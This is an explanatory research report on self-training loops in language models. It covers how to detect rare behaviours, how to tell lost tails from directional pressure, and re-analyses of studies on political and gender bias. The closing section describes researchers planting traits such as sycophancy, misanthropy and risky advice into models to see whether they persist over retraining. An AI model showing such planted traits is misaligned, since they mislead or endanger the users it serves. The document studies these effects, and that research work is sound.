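An evaluator needs 2,995 independent outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour at least once (from solving 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05). If none of those outputs shows the behaviour, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The behaviour may have become rarer without vanishing, and a self-training loop could later strengthen it.

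Measuring a change takes far more data than seeing one example. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. By the same standard formula, distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% takes about 47,000. Tail severity is even harder to estimate, because if 1% of outputs are in the tail, a sample of 1,000 contains only about ten of them.

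Repeating a few questions many times doesn't meet these requirements. An evaluation with eight questions has only eight independent questions, however many replies it collects. In Kaplan's data, correlation between wordings increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold. A better judge would barely help there, because the judge contributed 2% to 16% of the variability and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

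### Different causes, identical scores

However large the samples, two sets of scores cannot show whether answers disappeared because they were unusual or because they scored high. Suppose that in the example with 1,000 answers, the 42 toxic answers are unusual texts and the other 958 are common ones. A decoding rule that drops unusual texts would remove the 42 without using their scores, while a filter that rejects every score above 0.5 would remove the same 42 because of their scores. Both would leave 958 answers at 0.03, so the mean, shift function, bulk-and-tail split and relative density would be the same in both cases. If the toxic answers came from particular questions, the question-by-question comparison would also be the same.

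The ambiguity remains even when the whole distribution seems to have moved. For the exponential distribution, squaring the density had the same effect as halving every score, and a filter that is more likely to keep mild answers can also produce that effect. If it keeps an answer that scores *x* with probability e<sup>−*x*</sup>, it discards half of the answers and leaves the same exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5.

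More scores from the same two models would measure that shared distribution more precisely, but they would not show which of these explanations is correct. That takes other evidence, such as a record of what the filter discarded or a second run of the loop without the filter.

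## What tests across generations separate the two?

Researchers can often separate lost tails from directional pressure by rerunning a self-training loop with a different starting model, filter or training data and checking whether the average still moves in the same way. No single test always succeeds. Palaeontologists faced a similar problem decades earlier, but they couldn't rerun evolution. They had to separate the causes of a moving average using fossils, and some of their reasoning also applies to self-training loops.

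### Trends as changes in spread

Gould (1988) argued in *Trends as changes in variance* that biologists often mistake a change in a group's spread for a movement of the whole group, because they track extreme values, or averages that shift when species multiply or die out unevenly.

Gould's example of shrinking spread was baseball, where batting averages above .400 disappeared after Ted Williams hit .406 in 1941. A batting average is the share of a player's official attempts that end in a hit. *Variation on an evolutionary theme* (Dawson, 1996), a newspaper article about one of Gould's later books, attributes the disappearance to a shrinking spread among regular players rather than a decline in great hitting. Their mean stayed close to .260 for a century. If batting averages follow a bell curve with that mean, cutting the standard deviation from .045 to .030 (both invented figures) reduces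 the share of players above .400 from about 1 in 1,070 to about 1 in 650,000.

The mean stayed the same because the spread shrank symmetrically and because pitchers and fielders improved along with batters. A steady average can therefore hide directional pressures that cancel out.

In Gould's other main example, planktonic foraminifera, which are tiny shelled sea organisms, became larger on average in three separate periods. Gould attributed this to growing diversity. The founding species were small each time, so the range of sizes grew mainly upwards as new species appeared. The range of a behavioural metric with a long upper tail can instead shrink mainly from the top, which lowers the mean.

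### Driven and passive trends

McShea turned this idea into a set of tests in 1994. *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (McShea, 1996) explains that increases outnumber decreases within lineages in a driven trend. In a passive trend, the two are equally common, but a boundary, such as the minimum possible complexity of an organism, blocks change in one direction. In his simulations, each lineage can rise, fall, split or die out at every step, and the boundary cancels any move that would cross it. The group's mean rises even though lineages away from the boundary have no tendency to increase.

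Three tests help to distinguish the two kinds of trend when a mean has risen:

- The minimum test looks at the lowest value in the group. If it rises too, the trend is probably driven. If it stays the same, the trend could be either.
- The ancestor-descendant test compares species with their ancestors. Increases should outnumber decreases only in a driven trend.
- The subclade test looks at related species far from the boundary. If the trend is passive, their values should be roughly symmetrical even though the whole group is skewed. If it is driven, they should be skewed as well.

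In *Cope's Rule and the Dynamics of Body Mass Evolution*, Alroy (1998) compared probable ancestors and descendants among North American fossil mammals. He estimated the body mass of 1,534 species, mostly from the size of their molars, and matched 779 of them with an older species in the same genus. The younger species were 9.1% heavier on average, and were heavier in 57% of pairs. When he instead matched younger species with randomly chosen older ones, keeping the gaps in time and size realistic, the average difference fell to about 2%.

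This bias was large enough to explain most of the rise in average mass over 65 million years. But the lower limit on mammal size hardly changed in that time, so the minimum test alone would not have identified the cause.

*Evolutionary Trends* points out that the ancestor-descendant test fails if the ancestor is close to the boundary, because its descendants will probably have higher values whether the trend is passive or driven. A trend can also be both, and *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (Wang 2001) divides it into a passive and a driven portion.

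In *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*, Mix (2022) objects to calling chance processes "passive", because they also change populations. He thinks the useful question is whether the changes are consistently biased. He also warns that a large departure from a random model is strong evidence of a directional cause but doesn't measure how strong that cause is. Even a real bias doesn't establish that evolution favoured the trait itself, because organisms with the trait may have done well for another reason.

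McShea warns that the minimum test assumes diversity is growing. When diversity falls, the minimum should rise in either kind of trend. A self-training loop that loses its tails is losing diversity, so the ends of its score range may move inwards whatever the cause.

### Six tests for a self-training loop

Suppose a model's average toxicity has fallen over several generations. The model may be losing rare outputs whatever their scores, or something in the loop may favour low toxicity. The table gives the result to expect from each test in each case.

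| Test | Score-blind loss of rare outputs | Pressure towards low toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Run a score-blind copy of the loop | The copy falls as far | The copy falls less or not at all |
| Start from a model whose rare outputs are the mild ones | The average rises | The average falls |
| Repeat the run | Rises and falls if sampling causes the loss, consistent falls if decoding does | Consistent falls |
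| Put the rare outputs back | The average returns to its old level | The average stays lower if ordinary outputs have also become milder |
| Compare equally probable outputs | Toxic and mild ones survive equally often | Mild ones survive more often |
| Continue the run | The change levels off inside the original range | The average may pass beyond that range |

Each of these predictions can fail in particular circumstances.

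### Running a score-blind copy

One test is to run a copy of the original loop with the same model, prompts, sample size and decoding, but with the suspected step replaced by one that ignores scores. Guo and colleagues did this when they swapped a quality filter for a random one. Running the copy repeatedly gives the range of paths the average can take without the suspected pressure.

If retraining is too expensive, researchers can simulate the copy by resampling the scores, but the simulation has to include both the loop's random wandering and the evaluator's sampling error. Mix describes how the statistician Fred Bookstein similarly allowed for both random change in a lineage and error in measuring it.

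For example, suppose scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Each of 19 rounds trains on 4,000 outputs from the round before, and the evaluator scores 250 outputs at the start and 250 at the end. The standard deviation is about 0.07 for wandering and about 0.09 for evaluation error. Together they could easily change the measured mean by up to 0.22 in either direction (calculated here). The sample sizes come from Kovač and colleagues, but their loop also kept earlier text and could add fresh human posts, which would both reduce wandering.

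The baseline also matters. Kovač and colleagues divided each final value by the value after a single round of training on human text, which separates the effect of repeated training from the effect of training the model once.

A simulation that leaves out part of the training process can make ordinary losses look like selection. In the experiment with pictures of clothing, about twice as many runs lost their typical bags as random sampling predicted, even though no filter selected against bags. Retraining the actual model is therefore a more reliable test than only resampling scores.

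### Reversing the skew

For this test, researchers need a second starting model whose rare outputs lie at the other end of the scale. Relabelling the first model's scores isn't enough. Suppose the first model gives 958 answers that score 0.03 and 42 that score 0.70, as before, and the second gives the same two scores with the counts swapped. The table shows how three processes would change the two models' average scores.

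| Process | First model | Second model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting averages) | 0.058 | 0.672 | 0.614 |
| The 42 rare answers vanish | 0.030 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| A filter discards half of the toxic answers | 0.044 | 0.646 | 0.602 |
| Both averages move halfway to 0.20 | 0.129 | 0.436 | 0.307 |

Losing rare answers moves each model's average towards its own majority answer, so the gap between the averages widens. The filter lowers both averages. A pull towards a common value, such as a prior, also moves the averages in opposite directions, but it narrows the gap. Researchers therefore need to check whether the gap widens or narrows, as well as whether the sign flips.

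The way researchers create the second model can mislead them. If they fine-tune a mild model until most of its answers are toxic, it may drift back towards mildness in later rounds because of its original weights. Both models would then become milder even though nothing in the loop selected for low toxicity.

A less demanding version of the test tracks several metrics in a single run, some with rare high values and others with rare low values. A general loss of rare outputs should usually move each metric's average towards where most of its values lie. The metrics need to be largely unrelated, because otherwise losing one group of texts could explain all the changes.

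Kovač and colleagues' political experiments resemble this test. A model's initial bias shrank, grew or reversed depending on the political lean of the human text. But the same text trained the first model and supplied the fresh posts in later rounds, so the starting model and the later human input changed together. Separating their effects would require giving different starting models the same fresh posts.

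### Repeating the run

Repeated runs can separate chance from systematic causes, but not tail loss from directional pressure when both are systematic. For example, a decoding rule that removes improbable words acts in every run, just as a toxicity filter does.

Agreement among a few runs is also weak evidence of directional drift, because neutral sampling from a skewed distribution lowers the average in most runs. If each run had an even chance of falling, all five runs would fall about 3% of the time. In the earlier 30-sample example, where 74% of runs lose the behaviour, all five would fall 22% of the time.

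Researchers learn more from changing the size of the training set than from adding a few runs. If the typical change shrinks as each round uses more outputs, sampling probably causes much of it. If the change stays the same with ten times as many outputs, they should look for a systematic cause. Adding runs with new random seeds won't remove a bias that comes from starting weights or human text that all the runs share.

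### Putting the rare outputs back

Restoring the original toxic answers to the training data tests whether their loss accounts for the fall in the average. In the opening section, two models' averages fell to about 0.03, one because it lost its 42 toxic answers and the other because training halved every score. Researchers replace the 42 highest-scoring answers in each model's next training set of 1,000 with the original toxic ones. If both models reproduce their training sets, the first model's average returns to 0.058, but the second's reaches only 0.044 because its ordinary answers now score 0.015.

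A full recovery confirms that the tail was missing but not why it disappeared. A filter that rejected only toxic answers would have left the same gap, and restoring those answers would fill it equally well. To find the cause, researchers can add back two groups of equally improbable texts, one toxic and one mild, and track both through later rounds. A process that doesn't depend on toxicity should remove both groups at the same rate, whereas a filter against toxicity should remove the toxic group faster.

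The returned texts may also differ from the rest in topic, length or style. A control run should therefore receive the same number of ordinary texts from the same source. If the loop contains a judge, the added variety may give it new differences to select from, so researchers should measure the recovery before the judge selects again.

### Comparing equally probable outputs

Researchers can check directly whether a process treats equally probable outputs alike by recording each candidate's score, its probability under the model and whether it is kept for the next training set. The table gives an invented example.

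| Candidates | Number | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable and mild | 860 | 774 | 90% |
| Probable and toxic | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Improbable and mild | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Improbable and toxic | 60 | 18 | 30% |

Overall, 87% of the mild texts survive but only 54% of the toxic ones, so the toxic share falls from 10% to 6.4%. Toxic and mild texts of equal probability survive at the same rate, and toxic texts disappear more often only because a larger share of them are improbable. An analyst who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that the process favoured mild text.

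With real data, probability varies continuously, so an analyst could fit a logistic regression:

log odds of survival = *a* + *b* × log probability + *c* × score.

If the process removes improbable texts and ignores scores, *b* is positive and *c* is zero. If it selects against toxicity, *c* is negative.

An inaccurate measure of probability can make *c* look important when it isn't, because the regression then attributes part of probability's effect to the score. The analyst also has to measure the probability that the process acts on, which may be the probability of single tokens or of whole texts. Survival is easy to define when a filter selects texts for training, but harder to define in the next model, which rarely repeats a text exactly, so the analyst has to group texts into kinds.

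Mix's point about favoured traits also applies here. If a judge prefers long answers and toxic answers are usually short, *c* will be negative even though the judge ignores toxicity. Adding length to the regression would reveal this, but only if someone had measured it.

### Passing beyond the original range

Deleting outputs can't bring the average below the lowest original score, because it creates no new scores. Directional pressure can push the average below that score if each round of training produces new variation to select from, as in selective breeding. If only the upper tail disappears, the average can't even fall below the bulk's original average, which is 0.03 in the toxicity example.

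If the average passes these limits, that is good evidence that something besides deletion is changing it. An average that levels off within them is only weak evidence of tail loss, because directional drift can level off too. Selection by a judge can remove the differences between outputs that it depends on, and a toxicity score can't fall below zero.

A small baseline sample can make the original range look too narrow. If an evaluator takes two samples of the same size from an unchanged model whose scores are never tied, there is a 50% chance that the second contains a score lower than any in the first. If the first sample is ten times as large as the second, the chance falls to 1 in 11. Models can also produce outputs that were absent from their training data, and an average can move outside its original range by chance, so this test works best with repeated runs.

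### Attractors in the telephone game

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to measure a pull towards a common value. A model received a human-written text, produced a new version and passed only that version to a fresh copy of itself. This continued for 50 generations without retraining.

The researchers used 20 starting texts that varied in toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and ran each with five random seeds. They tested six models on three tasks, in which the model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each combination of model and task therefore produced 100 chains. For each property, they fitted a straight line to the results:

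final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

If the slope *s* is 1, differences between the starting texts persist to the end. If it is 0, the starting value makes no difference to the expected final value. Perez and colleagues define the strength of the attractor as 1 − *s*. Its position is the value *L* that the line leaves unchanged, so

*L* = *I* + *sL*, which gives *L* = *I*/(1 − *s*).

If *s* lies between −1 and 1, running more chains from the final texts should bring the values ever closer to *L*.

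For example, with *I* = 0.04 and *s* = 0.2, the attractor has a strength of 0.8 and a position of 0.05. A text that starts with a toxicity of 0.85 has a toxicity of 0.21 after 50 generations and 0.082 after 100.

The same line shows what happens to a whole distribution. If the starting scores have mean *m* and standard deviation σ, and every final score lies on the line, then

new mean = *L* + *s*(*m* − *L*), and new standard deviation = |*s*|σ.

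Here the mean falls from 0.20 to 0.08 and the standard deviation shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05. If the attractor had been at 0.20, the scores would have narrowed by the same amount, but the mean would not have changed. An attractor away from the starting mean therefore both narrows the distribution and shifts its mean. With real texts, scatter around the line adds some spread back.

Toxicity quickly converged to a narrow peak near zero. Its attractors were stronger than those of positivity and difficulty by 0.13 to 0.36, and than those of length by 0.24 to 0.47 (95% credible intervals). One chain began with an angry message calling someone an arrogant hypocrite. After copies of GPT-3.5 had continued it 50 times, it had become a tender tribute to a dead friend. Rephrasing it 50 times instead kept more of the original and produced a restrained note ending the friendship.

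An attractor near zero toxicity could arise because developers train models to avoid toxic text, or because mild text is more common. Perez and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models. Fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the attractor but hardly moved it. The base models apparently already tended towards mild text, possibly because developers had curated their training data. With only two models, this evidence is suggestive at best.

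The straight-line fit also has limits. Only five of the 20 starting texts, all social media comments, were chosen to cover the range of toxicity, so the slope for toxicity may depend heavily on them. For positivity, the final texts from the two Llama models formed two peaks. A straight line can give only one attractor, which may lie between the peaks, where few texts end up.

### Using the regression on retrained models

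Researchers could apply the same regression to a self-training loop by replacing the starting texts with several starting models and using each model's average score. For the two models in the reversed-skew example, the slope is 1.09 when the rare answers vanish, 0.98 when the filter discards toxic answers and 0.5 when both averages move halfway to 0.20. A slope above 1 means the models move apart, so they have no common attractor.

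The method would take a lot of compute. A design with 20 starting models and five seeds would require 100 complete self-training loops, whereas a telephone-game chain requires a model to write only 50 texts.

Errors in the starting averages can also create a false attractor. Suppose the true averages of the starting models have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the evaluator measures each with a standard error of 0.05. Even if the models never change, the expected slope is 0.8, so the regression will tend to show an attractor of strength 0.2 at the average starting score.

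Alroy corrected for this effect when he tested whether mammals were evolving towards a single best size. After the correction, heavier species tended to have descendants that were larger still, the opposite of what we would expect if there were a single best size. In a self-training loop, researchers can reduce the problem by scoring many more outputs from each starting model.

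## Do reports of growing bias reflect the loss of rare outputs?

Reports of growing bias partly reflect the loss of rare outputs, at least in a detailed study of political bias. When researchers repeatedly trained GPT-2 on news articles it had generated, its output became more right-leaning, and the disappearance of left-leaning articles could account for about half of the increase. The published figures don't show what caused the rest. Studies of gender bias and of politicians' tweets leave similar gaps.

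### A model that moved to the right

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 political articles from US news outlets, with a third each from outlets that the ratings service AllSides had classed as left, centre and right. This model, generation 0, then wrote a synthetic version of each article. The next model trained only on the synthetic articles, and the loop continued to generation 10.

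To write a synthetic article, the model received the original article's title and then each 64-token block of its text, predicting the next 64 tokens each time. Decoding was deterministic, which can remove rare outputs regardless of their political leaning. A classifier then labelled each article left, centre or right. It scored 0.92 out of 1 on human-written articles by F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

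Before any fine-tuning, 47.9% of GPT-2's articles were centrist and 46.8% were right-leaning, so only 5.3% were left-leaning. The right-leaning share was 53.7% at generation 0, peaked at 67.6% at generation 6 and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues plot the centre and left shares without printing exact values, but they put the centre share at about 35% throughout.

Random sampling of articles is unlikely to explain a rise of 13.9 points. If each generation had reproduced a random sample of 1,518 articles from its predecessor, the share would typically have changed by about 3 points over six rounds (this report's calculation). Chance differences between training runs could be larger, and they can't be ruled out because each set-up seems to have been run only once.

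### Deleting the left-leaning articles

If the centre share was 35% at generation 0, the left share was 11.3%. Deleting the left-leaning articles and rescaling the rest gives a right-leaning share of

53.7/(53.7 + 35) = 60.5%.

That is a rise of 6.8 points, or 49% of the observed rise. The table compares this with two other ways left-leaning articles could disappear. All three scenarios are this report's own calculations, not results from the study.

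| Scenario | Right | Centre | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 0, with centre at 35% | 53.7% | 35.0% | 11.3% |
| Left articles vanish, the rest keep their proportions | 60.5% | 39.5% | 0% |
| Every left article becomes a right one | 65.0% | 35.0% | 0% |
| Squaring the three shares and rescaling | 68.1% | 28.9% | 3.0% |
| Reported for generation 6 | 67.6% | at most 32.4% | at most 32.4% |

The estimate of one half is rough because the centre share can't have been 35% throughout. By generation 6, the centre and left together made up only 32.4% of articles. Deletion explains 64% of the rise if the centre share at generation 0 was 32%, and 35% of the rise if it was 38%. Deletion could explain the whole rise only if the centre share started at about 26%, which is hard to reconcile with the published description.

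The centre share also suggests that something besides deletion was happening. Deletion alone would have raised it from 35% to 39.5%, but it was at most 32.4% at the generation 6 peak. Deleting left-leaning articles also can't change the ratio of right-leaning to centre articles, which rose from about 1.5 at generation 0 to at least 2.1 at generation 6.

### What could explain the rest?

Right-leaning articles may have replaced most of the left-leaning ones. Every generation contained one article for each of the same 1,518 originals, so any left-leaning article that disappeared was replaced by another article. Wang and colleagues follow one example, an NBC News piece about Donald Trump and immigration. The classifier gave the original a 99% probability of being left-leaning, the generation 0 version a more than 99% probability of being centre, and the generation 4 version a more than 99% probability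 of being right-leaning.

Another possible explanation is sharpening. Squaring the shares raises the right-leaning share to 68.1%, close to the reported peak, without any preference for right-leaning text. This shows only that sharpening could produce a rise of this size, because a freely chosen exponent can match any single peak. Exact centre shares would provide a better test, since squaring would lower the centre share to about 29%.

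The decoding rule is unlikely to be the only cause. In the first version of the study, Wang and colleagues also tried beam search and nucleus sampling, and the right-leaning share rose with both. A pull back towards the original GPT-2 does not explain the rise either. Untuned GPT-2 produced fewer right-leaning articles than generation 0 did, so such a pull should have lowered their share.

The classifier may also have contributed to the measured rise in bias. Its accuracy on human articles is weak evidence of its accuracy on damaged text. By generation 10 the immigration article was mostly the words "the president" repeated, yet the classifier rated it 58% likely to be right-leaning. If it tended to label broken news prose as right-leaning, the measured share would rise as the writing got worse. Two results count against this as the main explanation. The right-leaning share levelled off after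 generation 6 while text quality continued to fall, and a variant with more training per round had worse text but less bias in the early generations.

Directional pressure is also possible, but it would have to come from the training itself, because the loop contained no filter or reward that used political lean. Right-leaning phrasing might, for example, be easier for GPT-2 to learn. Wang and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, which they call bias projection. They imagine splitting the model's parameters into a biased part and an unbiased part, and suggest that bias grows when the update that best reduces the training error also enlarges the biased part.

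This describes how bias would grow but doesn't identify the cause. If left-leaning articles disappear from the training data, fitting the remaining articles will also push the parameters towards the right. The researchers accept that sampling can add to bias in this way, by losing outputs to which a biased model already assigns low probability.

### Adding human articles back

Wang and colleagues argue that bias amplification is separate from model collapse, partly because preventing one didn't always prevent the other. They tried two remedies that keep human text in the training data. Preservation adds a random 10% of the human articles to each round of training, and accumulation keeps every earlier dataset, including the human one.

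With the balanced starting articles, both remedies kept the text coherent and reduced the bias. The right-leaning share at generation 10 was 41.9% with preservation and 42.7% with accumulation, well below the 53.7% at generation 0. Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment using 1,518 starting articles, all from the centre. Preservation again kept the text coherent, but the centre share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%.

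The second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the preserved articles were themselves all from the centre. Suppose human articles make up 10% of each training set and each model simply reproduces the mixture it trains on. If *h* is the share of some political label among the human articles and *r*<sub>0</sub> is its share at generation 0, its share at generation 10 is

*h* + 0.9<sup>10</sup>(*r*<sub>0</sub> − *h*).

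If the same assumption holds for accumulation, the share settles halfway between *h* and *r*<sub>0</sub> after one round. The table compares these predictions, which were calculated for this report, with the reported results.

| Experiment | Label | Generation 0 | Predicted by mixing alone | Reported at generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced articles, preservation | Right | 53.7% | 40.4% | 41.9% |
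| Balanced articles, accumulation | Right | 53.7% | 43.5% | 42.7% |
| Centre articles, preservation | Centre | 72.9% | 90.6% | 88.2% |

A calculation based on mixing alone comes within about 2.5 points of all three results. The match may be partly luck, because the models didn't always reproduce their training mixture. Generation 0, for instance, trained on balanced articles, but 53.7% of the articles it wrote were right-leaning. Still, the calculation shows that the centre share could have risen to 88% without any tendency to amplify bias. Wang and colleagues observe that bringing back human data reinforces whatever bias the data contain. Preserving a balanced set of articles in the centre experiment would have been a better test.

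The balanced experiment also counts against a steady push to the right. Without human text, the right-leaning share rose by an average of 2.3 points a round until it peaked. If the same push had continued under preservation, the share would have ended at about 55% instead of 42% (calculated here). Preserving 10% of human text stopped or greatly weakened whatever moved the share in the original loop.

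The researchers changed their conclusion about these remedies during revision. In the first version, they reported that preservation and accumulation both reduced bias amplification as well as collapse, and warned that the remedies might fail if the human data were biased. In the version published in December 2025, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead emphasise that bias amplification persists even when collapse is under control. The results for the balanced articles still support the first conclusion, but the centre-only experiment, added in revision, provided a case of persistence.

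That experiment offers a rough version of the mirrored-start test. The right-leaning share grew when the first model wrote mostly right-leaning articles, and the centre share grew when it wrote mostly centre ones. This fits a general loss of less common outputs better than it fits a fixed push to the right. But with preservation, the added centre articles could have produced the same change.

### Text quality and neurons

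Wang and colleagues measured collapse by the quality of the writing, so even if bias can grow without collapse in this sense, rare outputs may still be lost. A gibberish detector scored each sentence from 0 for noise to 3 for clean text, and they averaged the scores. Left-leaning articles could vanish without changing this average if the remaining articles were well written. The spread of political lean across the articles would have been a more relevant measure.

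The same difficulty affects their comparison of neurons. They examined 9,216 neurons in 66 versions of GPT-2 and looked for those whose weights changed along with the political share or with text quality. They found 3,243 associated with bias and 1,033 with quality, with 389 in both groups. They conclude that mostly different neurons drive the two changes.

The two groups share 389 neurons, close to the average of about 363 that unrelated groups of these sizes would share by chance (3,243 × 1,033/9,216, calculated here). This overlap gives little evidence of a common mechanism, but it doesn't show that the two functions are separate in the model. If no neuron had a real association, about 461 would still pass a 5% significance test, so many of the 1,033 may be false positives.

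The first version of the study used a stricter test that corrected for the number of neurons, and found 553 neurons associated with bias but only one with quality. Text quality may have been harder to link to individual neurons, for instance because its changes were smaller or noisier. Neither version compared bias with the loss of left-leaning articles, so the neuron counts can't distinguish between the two.

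### A simulation that squares its own distribution

Wang and colleagues also present a simulation in which bias grows without sampling error. It uses beta distributions, a family of curves for values between 0 and 1. Their formula is

density ∝ *x*<sup>*a*−1</sup>(1 − *x*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>, with mean *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The steps are as follows:

1. A "pre-trained" model learns from 100,000 values drawn from Beta(3,2), which has a mean of 0.6 and stands for biased data.
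2. The researchers draw 100,000 "real" values from Beta(2,2), which is symmetric around 0.5.
3. They fit a new curve to the real values, giving more weight to values that the pre-trained model considers likely.
4. They draw new values from the fitted curve, weight them by that same curve and fit again, for ten more rounds.

The fitted curve moves towards 0.6 and becomes steadily narrower. Without the weights, it stays at Beta(2,2).

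With so many values, each weighted fit is almost the same as multiplying two densities. The first fit multiplies Beta(2,2) by Beta(3,2), which gives Beta(4,3), with a mean of 0.571. Every later fit squares the current curve, as described earlier. The next two curves are Beta(7,5) and Beta(13,9), with means of 0.583 and 0.591.

The pull of the pre-trained model in the first round causes most of the movement, taking the mean from 0.5 to 0.571. The rest comes from contraction. Beta(4,3) is slightly skewed, with its mode at 0.6, and repeated squaring draws the mean towards the mode. Over the ten later rounds, the standard deviation falls from 0.175 to 0.007 (calculated here). The simulation shows bias growing without sampling error, but not without a loss of tails.

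The curve settles at 0.6, the mean of the biased pre-training data, only because of the numbers Wang and colleagues chose. If the real data had followed Beta(3,3), which is also symmetric around 0.5, the curve would have settled at 0.571. Their description of 0.6 as the pre-training mean therefore wrongly suggests that the loop returns to that mean.

The unweighted version doesn't test tail loss either. Fitting 100,000 values without weights removes hardly any of the tails, and losing both tails equally would have left the mean of a symmetric curve at 0.5.

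### Gender bias in synthetic biographies

Proskurina and colleagues' study of synthetic biographies includes a control that the GPT-2 study lacks. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on synthetic biographies and, as the control, retrained it repeatedly on the original human ones. They showed each model a human biography and asked it to choose between the person's profession and a fixed alternative, such as physician for a nurse.

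For each of 28 professions, the gap is the percentage of men's biographies that the model labels correctly minus the percentage for women's. The researchers summarise the gaps by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The synthetic biographies either continued a human-written opening or followed three human-written examples. Each new model started from either the previous round's model or an earlier one.

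| Training text | Starting model | Gap at the start | Gap in later rounds | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | Previous round | 13.2 | 11.3 to 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Continued from human openings | Previous round | 13.2 | 15.4 to 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Written from three examples | Previous round | 13.2 | 13.5 to 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Continued from human openings | Restarted | 13.2 | 14.2 to 18.3 | 17.9 |
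| Written from three examples | Restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 to 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap stayed above its starting value in every round with synthetic text and below it in every later round with human text. This is good evidence that synthetic text made a difference, rather than repeated training alone.

The control gives weaker support for amplification on another of their measures, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to men's and women's biographies. This measure moved from −0.093 to −0.106 in the synthetic run, which used the previous round's model to continue human openings. Proskurina and colleagues take this as further evidence of amplification, but the measure also moved to −0.103 with human biographies alone. They don't report a control for the aggregate social-bias score, which roughly doubled in the synthetic run.

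The summary gap has no sign, so it rises whenever the gaps in individual professions move further from zero overall, in either direction. In the same run, the signed average of the 28 gaps fell from 2.0 points in favour of men to 0.9 (calculated here from their figures). There was no general shift towards either gender. The gap grew in its original direction in 14 professions, shrank in five, changed sign in eight and stayed at zero in one.

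The summary also squares the gaps, so a few large ones dominate it. Attorneys, nurses and filmmakers account for 80% of the increase in the squared gaps (calculated here). For attorneys, the gap in favour of men grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points, and for nurses the gap in favour of women grew from 8.8 to 42.8. Both changes fit the claim that training strengthened existing stereotypes, but the gaps for other professions moved erratically. The gap for physicians went from 14.8 to 29.0, 14.8, 5.1, 43.7 and 11.8 over the same rounds.

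Even a steady increase in measured bias does not necessarily mean that the model associates a profession more strongly with one gender. Suppose a model scores the evidence that each person is a nurse, and answers "nurse" when the score is above a cut-off. Among actual nurses, the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for men and women. The average score is 2.5 standard deviations above the cut-off for women and 1.5 above it for men. The model then correctly labels 99% of the women and 93% of the men, a gap of 6 percentage points. If the model becomes more likely to answer "physician" for everyone, and the cut-off rises by 1.5 standard deviations, it correctly labels 84% of the women and 50% of the men. The gap grows to 34 points, although the difference between men's and women's scores has not changed.

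Loss of rare biographies could still be the cause, but this explanation is less convincing for the run with the largest gap. Each synthetic biography in that run began with the first 30 tokens of a human one, which made up nearly half of its text on average. Those tokens often reveal the person's gender, so biographies of male nurses couldn't easily disappear from the training data. The model could still have lost unusual details in the parts it wrote. Counting the men and women in each profession after every round, and comparing what the model wrote about them, would help to separate these explanations.

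### Senators' tweets from both sides

Kovač and colleagues came closer to a mirrored start. They divided tweets by US senators into left-wing and right-wing sets, then ran a separate loop on each of five mixtures, ranging from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing. A language model scored the political lean of the output from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right), with 50 as neutral.

Output from the most left-wing and most right-wing mixtures became more neutral, so the two moved in opposite directions. A fixed push towards one side would have moved them the same way. In the intermediate mixtures, a moderate left-wing bias grew, while a moderate right-wing bias turned into a left-wing one.

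Kovač and colleagues also sorted the tweets into eight bands. Extreme tweets on both sides became less common and neutral ones more common, while the shares of moderate left-wing and right-wing tweets stayed about the same. A loss of extremes can therefore explain much of the movement towards neutral. In a set of only left-wing tweets, for example, losing the extreme ones moves the average to the right.

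Whether this was score-blind tail loss depends on how common the extreme tweets were at the start. If they were rare, a process that removes rare outputs could have replaced them with neutral ones regardless of their politics. A pull towards neutral text is more likely if they were common in the most partisan mixtures. The two averages would move closer together in either case, so the narrowing gap doesn't show which one happened.

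Loss of extremes on both sides doesn't easily explain the lean to the left. The asymmetry became stronger when Kovač and colleagues excluded neutral tweets, and they suggest that there was also a separate tendency towards left-wing content. The models' original weights are a plausible source, since every generation restarted from a pretrained model. In loops that used only one model type, the leftward lean seemed somewhat stronger for Falcon3-1B and weaker for Llama-3.2-1B. The differences were small, but an influence from the original weights would produce differences like these.

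## What happens to a planted trait when models are retrained on their own outputs?

A planted trait usually fades or stays about as strong, and occasionally grows sharply, if each new model restarts from the same original weights and trains on its predecessor's outputs. The trait grows far more reliably if each model starts from its predecessor's weights and learns to prefer the predecessor's answers to the original model's. Both findings come from *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* by Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026). An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

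### Seven planted traits

Roe and colleagues worked with open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The traits were mystical effusiveness ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, a tendency to give risky advice ("misalignment") and pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They used three kinds of training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains a chat model to reproduce example answers to users' questions.
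- Synthetic-document fine-tuning trains a model on free-standing documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that this often, but not always, implants a genuine belief.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the model pairs of answers and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

With the first two methods, a run went as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tuned an initial model on a few examples of the trait, which produced the seed model.
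2. The seed model wrote new answers or documents from prompts that didn't hint at the trait.
3. A fresh copy of the initial model trained on those texts and then wrote the next batch.
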